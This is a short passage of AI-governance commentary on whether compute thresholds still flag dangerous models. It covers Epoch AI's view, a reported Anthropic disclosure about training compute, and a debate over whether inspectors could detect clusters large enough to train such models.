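Epoch AI still considers compute thresholds useful. Developers decide how much compute to use before training, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and the most advanced abilities will probably continue to appear first in the models that use the most compute. A threshold can therefore indicate which models deserve attention, even if it predicts their abilities poorly.

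Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which makes it more urgent to know how much compute dangerous abilities require. backslashN calls the disclosure bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute, because clusters too small to monitor may soon be able to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replies that this depends on where the dangerous abilities begin. If Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and methods have since become three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP. That would take about 40,000 H100s three months, and inspectors could find a cluster of that size far more easily than Swift's workstation. If Nesov's guess is right, a compute cap could restrict general agents at that level for some time, though it would not stop a racing drone.
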